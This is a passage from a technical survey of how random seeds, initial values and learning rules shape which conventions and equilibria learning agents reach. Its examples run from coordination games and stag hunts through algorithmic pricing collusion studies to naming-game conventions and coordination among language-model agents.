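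The same researchers trained an agent to use colour hints instead by rewarding them early in training. The agent kept using colour hints after the reward ended, and it could play well with some partners, averaging 21.78 with the fourth-round agents from Off-Belief Learning. But Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 with it, compared with 22.81 with a partner that used rank hints. Ordinary training had not reached this workable convention from any of the five seeds, though a temporary change in the reward was enough to produce it.

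## Experiments in which the agents' interests differ

Partners in Hanabi or Overcooked share one score, so a convention that is good for one is equally good for the other. When agents earn separate rewards, equilibria can also differ in which agent benefits more. The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go together, the one who hears their favourite gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

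Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria, and each gives 2 to the player who prefers that concert and 1 to the other. If both players start by choosing each concert half the time, a player's own favourite is worth 1 on average and the other concert only ½, so each player at first learns to choose their favourite more often. But the more often one player does this, the more reason the other has to give in. When both use the same learning rule, a small bias in the starting policies or chance events during training can decide who gives in first. Each player averages 1.5 over many seeds, even though the payoffs are unequal in every run that settles on a concert.

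If players from separate runs are paired, half of the pairs choose the same concert. In a quarter of the pairs, each player chooses their own favourite, and in the remaining quarter, each chooses the other's favourite. Players who choose different concerts both get zero, so the average cross-play payoff is 0.75.

### Several ways to cooperate

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies an asymmetric version of this game. Meeting at Bach pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while meeting at Stravinsky pays 2 to each. If the players learn a single round by replicator dynamics and each starts equally likely to choose either composer, they settle on Bach. If player 2 instead starts with a 40% chance of choosing Bach, they settle on Stravinsky, which halves player 1's payoff and doubles player 2's.

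When the game repeats, the players can also alternate between the concerts, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each of the three arrangements is best by some reasonable standard. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total, always choosing Stravinsky gives the most equal split, and alternating gives the highest product of the two payoffs, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best by all three standards. Many tests of cooperative learning use games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have a single obvious way to cooperate.

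The first learner was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which accounts for how changing its own policy will affect its partner's next update. Each policy depended on the last pair of actions. Stastny and colleagues computed the gradients exactly, so the starting policies should account for all the differences between runs. In 40 runs, most pairs ended close to one of the three arrangements, with average payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34. When players from different runs met, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70.

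Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's comes to 6 in all three arrangements, so this sum can be used to judge averages over different arrangements. By this measure, pairs trained together achieved about 90% of what was possible and pairs from separate runs 45%. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the policies resemble tit-for-tat, so each punishes departures from the arrangement it learned, even when its partner is just following a different one.

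The second learner, a variant of an algorithm called amTFT, trains one policy to maximize an explicitly chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish the partner. It switches to the punishing policy when the partner stops cooperating. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare measures, the total payoff and one that penalizes inequality.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximize the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
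| Both maximize the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalize inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalize inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When both agents used the same measure, the seed hardly mattered. But the agents earned nothing if their designers had chosen different measures, regardless of which agent used which. Fixing the measure therefore removes most of the seed's influence, but it requires the designers to agree on a measure beforehand.

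As one remedy, each agent could announce which measures it accepts, and the two could then pick at random from those that both accept. This flexibility is harmless in the lever game, because the players don't care which good lever they use, but here it can be exploited. If player 2 accepts either measure and player 1 accepts only the total, they will always go to Bach. Stastny and colleagues find that flexible agents avoid breakdowns but that each side gains by becoming inflexible.

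### Stag hunts with deep learners

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the same equilibrium, and their interests diverge only when one hunts alone. The starting point of training can determine whether they learn to cooperate. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) gave an early demonstration of this. In its game, hunting together pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and a lone hunter loses g. Hunting therefore pays more than foraging on average only if the partner hunts with probability above (1 + g)/(2 + g), which is 2/3 when g is 1 and approaches 1 as g grows.

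Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 100 pairs of policy-gradient agents for each setting, with 2,000 rounds per pair and a 5% chance of a random action. Selfish agents often ended up foraging. Their paper gives averages over each set of pairs, not a count of the pairs that hunted.

As a remedy, they gave each agent a share α of its partner's reward and 1 − α of its own, which multiplies the threshold by 1 − α. With equal weights, the threshold is below one half however dangerous it is to hunt alone, so players who initially choose between the two actions almost evenly will learn to hunt. Making only one of the two agents prosocial also helped. The pattern held in three games on a small grid, where convolutional networks chose moves from an image of the board. In one of them, a player could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points.

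In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested harsher penalties for hunting stag alone. Two agents each received 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, it lost an amount set between 5 and 100, and the other received 3. Across ten seeds per penalty, agents trained with PPO rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and they reached it less often as the penalty grew.

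Their theorem limits how often this can happen when the starting probabilities are uniform. Let ε be the gain from joining a stag hunter divided by the loss from hunting alone, so ε = 1/6 for the mildest penalty. Stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts it with probability above 1/(1 + ε). If both players start below that threshold, they are certain to end at hare. The chance of reaching stag is therefore at most

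1 − 1/(1 + ε)²,

which is 26.5% for the mildest penalty and about 2% for the harshest. The bound is generous, since it counts every start with even one player above the threshold as a success. For the gradient rule in the theorem, the basin calculation described earlier gives 4.1% and 0.02%. At 4.1%, ten seeds would all miss the stag equilibrium about two times in three, so ten seeds cannot measure such a rate.

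Tang and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead of drawing more seeds. Their method trains agents on several versions of the game with random rewards, tests the resulting policies in the original game and keeps the best. In any stag hunt, training on N random versions produces the stag policy with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 99.4% when N is 10. The method also found cooperative strategies in two grid games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing others. Standard training had always settled on a lower-reward equilibrium there.

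Neither paper gives precise rates. Shcherbinin and colleagues' counts over 100 seeds are more exact, but they come from small policies without neural networks.

### A thousand pricing sessions

Studies of simulated pricing provide far more runs to compare. Economists worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms, a form of collusion that is hard to address under competition law. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

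Their market has two sellers with identical costs of 1 per unit. In each period both choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and the cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. If each seller maximized its profit in a single period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The profit gain measures where the sellers end up between these cases:

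Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Each seller is a Q-learner that remembers the last pair of prices. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 such pairs, so each seller's table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 values. In the main experiment, the probability that a seller tries a random price starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training stops when neither seller's highest-valued price after any pair has changed for 100,000 periods.

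Every session starts with the same table of the profits a seller would expect if its rival chose prices at random. The sessions differ in their starting prices and in the random prices the sellers try, so they measure the effect of chance during learning but not the effect of random starting weights.

| How prices settled | Share of 1,000 sessions | Average profit gain | Share at a Nash equilibrium |
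|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers at one constant price | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Constant but unequal prices | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

The profit gain varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.112, but the sessions ended in very different arrangements. Even the sessions in which both sellers settled on one constant price ended at ten different prices, from 1.62 to 1.97. The most common, 1.78, accounted for 19% of them. Based on the published shares, two of these sessions chosen at random would have the same price only about 13% of the time.

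Which seller benefits also depends on chance. The sellers are identical, yet more than a third of sessions ended with one permanently charging less than the other. Under the demand formula, for example, a seller charging 1.74 earns about 24% more profit than one charging 1.82. When Calvano and colleagues made one seller more efficient, the gains from high prices went disproportionately to the less efficient one.

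High prices appeared in many settings. The average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### Initial values that lock in a price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More*, first posted in 2025, that the starting values alone can produce high prices. In their model, sellers explore for a fixed number of periods and then always charge the price they value most.

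When exploration ends, a high price locks in if two conditions hold. First, every seller must estimate that this price is worth more than any other, both in the current situation and after a period in which all sellers charged it. Second, after such a period, no seller may estimate that another price is worth more than the seller would earn by charging the high price forever. The sellers then keep charging the high price and stop revising their estimates of what undercutting would earn, even if those estimates are badly wrong.

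Now draw every initial value independently and uniformly between 0 and K. Let R be the most that any value can change during exploration. If K is greater than 2R, a price can start so far ahead that no sequence of exploratory choices could overturn its lead. K must also be small enough that no estimate can exceed the value of charging the high price forever. With n sellers and k prices, the probability of locking in a given high price is then at least

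ρ^(n kⁿ), where ρ = (1/k)(1 − 2R/K)ᵏ.

Here ρ is the chance that the high price leads by the required margin for one seller in one situation. The exponent counts all the sellers and situations because the proof requires this lead for every seller in every situation.

This guaranteed minimum probability is below 1 in 256 for two sellers with two prices, and below 1 in 10⁵²⁹ for the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues use. The true probability may be much higher, since a lead in only two situations can be enough. Chica and colleagues call the bound crude and use it only to show that the probability is not zero.

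The theorem's conditions also exclude the well-known simulations by Calvano and colleagues. The learning rates used during exploration must add up to less than 1/4, so the theorem covers only programs that learn very little before they stop exploring. Calvano and colleagues used a rate of 0.15 in every period, so their sellers would exceed this limit in the second period of a session that lasts hundreds of thousands of periods. Exploration in their simulations is long enough to largely erase the initial values.

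A second theorem assumes that every value starts at zero, so no price has an initial advantage. With some probability, all the sellers choose the same high price throughout exploration, so they learn that it earns a profit but nothing about the other prices. For two sellers and 15 prices, the guaranteed probability is at most 1 in 50,625. The same argument applies to the competitive price if it earns a profit, so random choices during exploration can lead to either outcome.

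### Sellers from other training runs

A firm would probably train its pricing program before using it, and the program would then face rivals trained elsewhere. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with nearly the same market and 20 possible prices. They trained pairs of sellers separately, froze their policies and matched sellers from different pairs. High prices consistently broke down, and the sellers charged roughly the competitive price. More rounds of play did not restore high prices unless the sellers resumed learning, and even then the recovery took many rounds.

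Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted to the behavior of one particular rival. They then let sellers observe only their own last price, which forced the policies to follow simpler patterns. In some versions of the market, high prices then survived with new rivals trained from different seeds. But a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so a rival free to respond could undercut it without retaliation.

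Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs that differed only in their seeds. They measured prices instead of profits, on an index where 0 is again the competitive level and 1 is monopoly. Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Across 2,000 random matchings of sellers from different pairs, the average was 0.134, or 80% lower.

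The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the two sellers came from different pairs that had settled on the same price. Two sellers from pairs that had both settled on 1.78, for example, would keep charging 1.78 if both had charged it in the last period. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 possible starting pairs of prices, and from most of these, sellers that had not trained together could not reach the high price, because each original pair had learned its own way of returning to it.

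Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test in their original study but let the sellers keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

### Punishment or an accident of training

These results reopen the question of why the prices were high. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues argue that their sellers had learned to do this. The researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period while the other followed its learned policy. The other seller cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the original prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the first seller's total profit.

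Calvano and colleagues also point out that after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further, which looks more like a price war than a simple return to the earlier prices. When punishment could not work, because the sellers had no memory or cared little about future profits, prices were much lower and the profit gain was small. The gain was only 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, although they note that changing this factor also changes the effective speed of learning.

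Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the basic pattern but dispute its meaning. When they forced one seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after undercutting. On its own, this is weak evidence against reading the cuts as punishment, because a strict punishment rule could also respond to any departure from the agreed price. The stronger evidence is that 914 of the pairs eventually reached the same outcome from all 225 possible price combinations, so those sellers return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

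To test how much of this behavior depended on training, they filled the sellers' tables with random values. These sellers returned exactly to their earlier prices after 70% of disturbances, compared with 99% for trained sellers. Trained sellers also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14. But a return to earlier prices does not by itself show that sellers learned to punish price cuts. A price war after a small cut does not show this either, because a fixed rule for moving among 225 price pairs may not take the shortest route back.

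In another test, the sellers faced a program that charged a high price until its rival undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 trained sellers, 77% undercut this program within four periods, which permanently ended the high price. Sellers with a general understanding of punishment should have avoided this.

The most important disagreement is about whether undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best possible sequence of prices against each rival's frozen policy, which raised profits by an average of 17.5%. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

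Calvano and colleagues had classified half of their sessions as Nash equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the check behind that classification as testing only a single price change from the usual path, followed by a return to the learned policy. A longer plan can be profitable even when no single price change is, because it can lead the rival into situations where its policy is weak. Differences in training also explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show how often such training ends in an equilibrium.

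On the whole, the evidence favours the view that high prices depend on the two sellers having trained together. The rival's response does deter the simplest kind of undercutting, so punishment is partly real. But the sellers do not deter a new rival in the same way, and even the original rival's response does not deter a better-planned deviation. If the exact calculation is right, nearly all of the 1,024 pairs stopped somewhere other than an equilibrium. In that case, the seeds affected where each pair stopped learning, not which equilibrium it reached. These outcomes persist because the sellers no longer try the prices that would improve their profits.

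### Adapting to a new rival

A firm might let its program keep learning after deployment, so frozen policies are an extreme case. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) examined whether high prices can return quickly enough to matter. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners with different seeds, learning rates and exploration schedules, producing 1,000 policies. They sorted the policies by how well each had colluded in training and how well it withstood a rival that exploited it. The sellers then met new rivals and continued to learn at one of three speeds. Most tests lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

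Luo and colleagues treated the choice of policy type and learning speed as a game between the firms and looked for its equilibria. In one equilibrium, both firms deploy a policy that colluded in training but is easy to exploit, and let it learn fast. These firms achieved about 70% of the profit gain from full collusion. In another, firms choose at random among three options, and they achieved about 50%. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning.

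The sellers' initial values strongly affected these results. Luo and colleagues rescaled each trained table without changing which price it favoured in any situation. They set the values either optimistically, at the level successful collusion would produce, or pessimistically, at the level of competition. When a seller with optimistic values earns low profits, it lowers its estimate and tries another price. Ordinary profits already match pessimistic values, so a seller that starts with them is less likely to change its price. Bertrand and colleagues found that optimistic starting values led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way.

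With pessimistic initial values, the best policies were harder to exploit, and the profit gain was lower. When firms could choose between optimistic and moderately pessimistic values, only the pessimistic options appeared in the equilibrium that Luo and colleagues report. Optimistic firms did well against each other but lost too much to pessimistic rivals. Shorter tests also favoured policies that were hard to exploit. High prices did not persist when one firm had lower costs, whereas Calvano and colleagues found substantial collusion between firms with unequal costs. The difference suggests that their result depended on giving both firms the same learning program.

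Two other studies of firms that choose their own learning settings seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated a million combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. They found a single equilibrium, with prices only slightly above the competitive level, and concluded that highly collusive prices require the designers to coordinate. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) proved that when firms choose exploration rates for sellers without memory, every equilibrium is collusive.

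The two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Conjeaud counts any profit above the competitive level as collusive, which could include the equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues describe as nearly competitive. Conjeaud also judges firms by their average profit in the very long run, while Carissimo and colleagues count all profits over 40,000 rounds, including the cost of learning. In Conjeaud's simulations, each firm has an incentive to explore more than is best for the two together, which lowers prices without making them fully competitive.

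### From small tables to neural networks

Almost all of this evidence comes from sellers that store a separate value for every price in every situation. Once they stop trying a price, its value stops changing, so they can keep underestimating the profit from undercutting. A neural network uses shared weights, so its estimates for untried prices keep changing as the seller learns about other prices. These changes might correct a mistaken estimate or make an accurate one worse.

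Table size can also affect the results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 while keeping training at two million steps. The average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, and its standard deviation across pairs fell from 0.13 to below 0.003. The seed may have made so little difference mainly because the pairs had learned so little. A table for 200 prices holds eight million values, and each step updates only one of them, so at least three-quarters never changed.

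Deep learners can also reach high prices, but less consistently than tabular learners. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reviews several studies that found prices above the competitive level, including one in which deep Q-networks reached such prices faster than tabular learners. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared tabular learning with three deep methods in several markets. Tabular learning led to collusion in every market, whereas the deep methods' results depended on the market and the algorithm. In the simplest market, one version of PPO sometimes reached competitive prices and sometimes collusive ones. Methods that learn only from their current policy's experience, such as PPO, generally colluded less than those that reuse old experience.

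It is also harder to tell when a deep learner has finished learning. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did not apply a common convergence test to its three algorithms. PPO keeps exploring throughout training, and deep Q-networks can forget what they learned. Here too, unfinished learning could be mistaken for a difference in strategy between seeds.

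The experiments with table-based agents show that identical programs can reach high prices through arrangements that only the original pair can maintain. The Hanabi experiments found the same dependence on training partners in deep networks, so it is reasonable to expect it in deep pricing agents too. But the rates from small tables, such as the 80% fall with new rivals, do not apply to deep agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave deep pricing agents to future work. Their rematching and forced-price tests would work on networks unchanged, but their count of where all 225 price pairs lead depends on the small table.

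## Conventions in populations of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network pretrained to predict text and then usually fine-tuned to follow instructions. Researchers can build a group of agents by giving several copies of one model separate prompts and memories. The copies start with identical weights, so random initialization cannot explain why two groups built from the same model settle on different conventions.

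Language-model agents generate text by randomly sampling each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Groups also differ in which agents interact, and researchers may word the prompts differently. Each agent's prompt can include a record of earlier rounds, so a group can adopt a convention without any change to the weights. A seed affects the weights only if researchers train the model further.

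### A naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether groups of language models would agree on a name. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24, and each chooses a name from a list of letters. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters and shows the letters in random order. The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention the group.

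Groups came to use a single name with each of the four models tested, in groups of up to 200 agents, and when choosing from all 26 letters. With a list of ten letters, groups settled on some much more often than others. If the models treated the names alike, as self-play treats the nine good levers in the lever game, groups would settle on each name about equally often.

The clearest evidence comes from simulations with only two letters, Q and M, run 40 times per model. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), lists the counts. The last two columns show the share of the group that had to be committed agents, who always use the other letter, to overturn an established convention.

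| Model | First choices of M by single agents | Simulations ending on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

Individual Llama 3 agents initially chose M slightly less often than Q, yet every group settled on M. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Both letters are equilibria under the payoffs, but only M was stable for these agents.

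The evidence for a bias is weaker for Claude. Its groups split 26 to 14 between the two letters, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. The two letters were also equally hard to overturn. Bias also depends on which names the agents choose between. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 simulations, but F over J in only 24, which is well within the range of chance.

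### Where the collective bias comes from

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias toward M to how agents respond to their early encounters. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter after a match and switches to its partner's after a mismatch. Neither habit favours M, but a difference appears in the third encounter. An agent that chose M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, next chooses M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time, although the two rates would be equal if it treated the letters alike. Small differences of this kind make M more common, so agents match on it more often and repeat it.

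An individual agent therefore has the bias, even though its first choice does not show it. One could detect the bias without any interaction by giving a single copy of the model invented histories and comparing its answers.

Pretraining can also bias agents towards a convention more directly. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents strongly preferred A before any interaction, and groups settled on it. Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Given two random strings of characters, it chose between them almost evenly at first, but by the second encounter it chose one of them with a probability of 63%. This suggests that pretraining alone can create such a bias, although the test measured only the first three choices and did not follow a group to agreement.

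Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this advice would not produce agreement across a group, because different pairs succeed first with different names, and the group would stay divided if they all kept to those names. They also note that every model they asked answered that it was playing against one opponent.

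Recognizing the game might explain why agents try to match, but not why they favor M over Q, since the two names are equivalent in the theory of coordination games. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues' argument in the reply that groups do not systematically settle on the same name is weak, because all 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. A preference this regular probably comes from training, even if it appears in no text about naming games.

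### Larger groups and different models

The same team and a fourth researcher then studied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded a model's choice probabilities for each memory and ran simulations from the stored numbers, so running 1,000 simulations per setting took little compute.

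Chance mattered less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the share of simulations that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% over four increasing group sizes. Two simulations would therefore end on different words 47% of the time at the smallest size and never at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

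To explain this, Flint and colleagues follow the share xₖ of agents that have memory k. In a very large group, random encounters average out and the shares obey

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. All agents begin with an empty memory, so every simulation starts from the same point and follows the same path. For some models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable, but the empty start lies in the basin of only one of them. A small group can reach the other because a few chance encounters can carry it across the basin boundary.

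*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority opinion influenced agents in groups of 20 to 500. As group size increased, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' built-in bias tended to shrink. In a large group that already has a majority, the initial split may therefore affect the group's final opinion more than the model's built-in bias does.

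Simulations of one model can agree on a convention while simulations of another model settle on a different one. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

### Policies written as code

A language model can also write a complete policy before play begins. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a game's description and asked for a program that plays both roles. They treat each program as analogous to one self-play training run. The model's weights never change, so two programs from the same model differ only through sampling, but each program keeps whatever convention the model wrote into it.

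One of their games extends the pet game described earlier, in which Alice signals to Bob with a light and his guess earns or loses 10 points. In this version, Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the pet and guarantees the pair a total of 5. The prompt was to write a program that would do well with the independently written partners it would play with.

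Hayler and colleagues collected six programs from each of five models. They then repeated the test with the same written rule added to each model's prompt. The rule was to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. Each arrow in the table points from the average score without the rule to the average score with it.

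| Model | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 → 6.67 | 3.33 → 3.50 | 0.68 → 3.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 → 5.00 | 9.54 → 5.00 | −3.03 → 4.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 → 5.00 | 10.00 → 5.00 | −1.63 → 4.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 → 5.00 | −7.50 → 5.00 | 1.20 → 4.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 → 5.83 | −3.33 → 4.25 | 0.26 → 4.44 |
| Average | 9.75 → 5.50 | 2.41 → 4.55 | −0.51 → 4.46 |

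The gap between self-play and cross-play seen in small networks thus reappears here, although nobody trained the agents on the game. The same-model scores are rough because each comes from only three pairs of programs. Grok's 3.33 is what two matches and one clash would give. If Claude's programs were evenly split between two conventions, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three pairs clash, so its low score is not strong evidence that they coordinate worse than chance.

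GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro coordinated almost perfectly with their own programs but lost points with those of other models, so different samples from one language model are a poor substitute for different language models. In the card game Yokai, by contrast, Wolski and colleagues found that different seeds were a good substitute for different implementations of one training method.

The models often chose a code by putting the words in a supposedly alphabetical order, but they used different orders. Some paired "cat" with "on" because they put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In another game, the programs could choose a lever worth 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. All six of Claude's programs chose the arrow, while Gemini's reliably chose the higher reward. A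 small network that receives only numbered actions has no such labels to use.

The written rule gives up a chance of 10 points for a nearly certain 5, which helps with an unfamiliar partner but hurts when models already agree. In a card game with two equally good conventions, alphabetical order led programs from different models to choose the same one, and they averaged 9.53 out of 10. The rule lowered this to 7.10, less than the 8 points available from the safe option. In a ten-round signalling game, where partners had time to build a convention, the rule raised the average between different models from 25 to 36 but lowered the average within a model from 76 to 40. Always taking the safe option would have earned 50.

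### Copies that choose as they play

Hayler and colleagues also tested models that choose each action during play. In the pet game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 without the rule and 5.00 with it. Although the copies had identical weights, they did not share a code. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which pet it saw. Newer models do not consistently avoid the problem. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 11%.

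In a small version of Hanabi, most failures came from conventions that only one player was using. For example, one player might assume that every hinted card should be played when its partner hadn't meant that. Hayler and colleagues also note that the Hanabi scores in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, while other research scores those games as zero.

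Copies of a language model coordinate better when they have to choose the same action than when they have to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model played single-round games without communicating and beat the Nash equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, but open-weight models fell below it in games that required different actions. Such games are harder because identical copies choose each action with the same probability. If each copy independently chooses A with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 1 when p is 0 or 1. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. To differ more often than that, the copies need something that distinguishes them, such as different roles in the prompt.

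### Training language models together

Further training adds a second source of variation, and pooled results cannot separate it from sampling during play. Suppose a share sᵣ of games played by agents from training run r ends on convention A, and let s be the average over runs. Then

s(1 − s) = average of sᵣ(1 − sᵣ) + variance of sᵣ.

The first term on the right comes from sampling during play and the second from training. If half the games end on A, each training run may produce A about half the time, or half the runs may always produce A and the rest never. Distinguishing these cases requires many games from each of many training runs.

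Researchers often train only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices to an existing weight matrix. In the standard form, one matrix starts at random and the other at zero, so their product is zero and every seed begins with exactly the pretrained policy. The random matrix still affects the direction of the first updates. In *DICE* (2026), a method for steering groups of language models to one equilibrium, the seed sets the adapter's initial weights, the order of the data and the sampled games. Another version trains a new decision layer, which starts from random weights.

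In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) come closest to counting outcomes across training runs. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B in 16 separate runs and played 50 games with each. The players rarely reached an equilibrium before fine-tuning but usually did afterwards. In games with several equilibria that required coordination, the fine-tuned players tended to settle on one.

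This agreement may reflect the training, which included questions about the best reply and rewarded answers that fitted a chosen equilibrium. Players from different runs also coordinated, but they exchanged two rounds of messages first, so they could have agreed on an action without having learned the same convention. In Chicken, where the players must choose different actions, even fine-tuned players that exchanged messages succeeded only after a separately trained model added instructions to the game.

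Reinforcement learning can also override cooperative tendencies from pretraining. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. They hid the dilemma's name and labelled its actions A and B. Ordinary training, in which each agent maximized its own return, consistently led to greedy play in all three games, as it does in small networks.

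They then used a different update, Advantage Alignment. Let A¹ₜ and A²ₜ be how much better than expected the two agents' actions at time t turn out for them. In place of A¹ₜ alone, the first agent learns from

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where γ discounts more distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has recently done well, the term encourages actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term discourages them. The trained models cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. As in the small games, changing the learning rule changed the outcome from the same starting policy.

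### Open questions about shared starting weights

No study appears to have trained many groups of language models with different seeds, paired agents from separate runs without letting them talk first, and counted how many conventions emerged. The driving experiment with a shared imitation policy suggests that such runs might reach the same convention, but its agents were also penalized for departing from that policy. Without that penalty, small differences in early training could still grow, as they do in the lever game.

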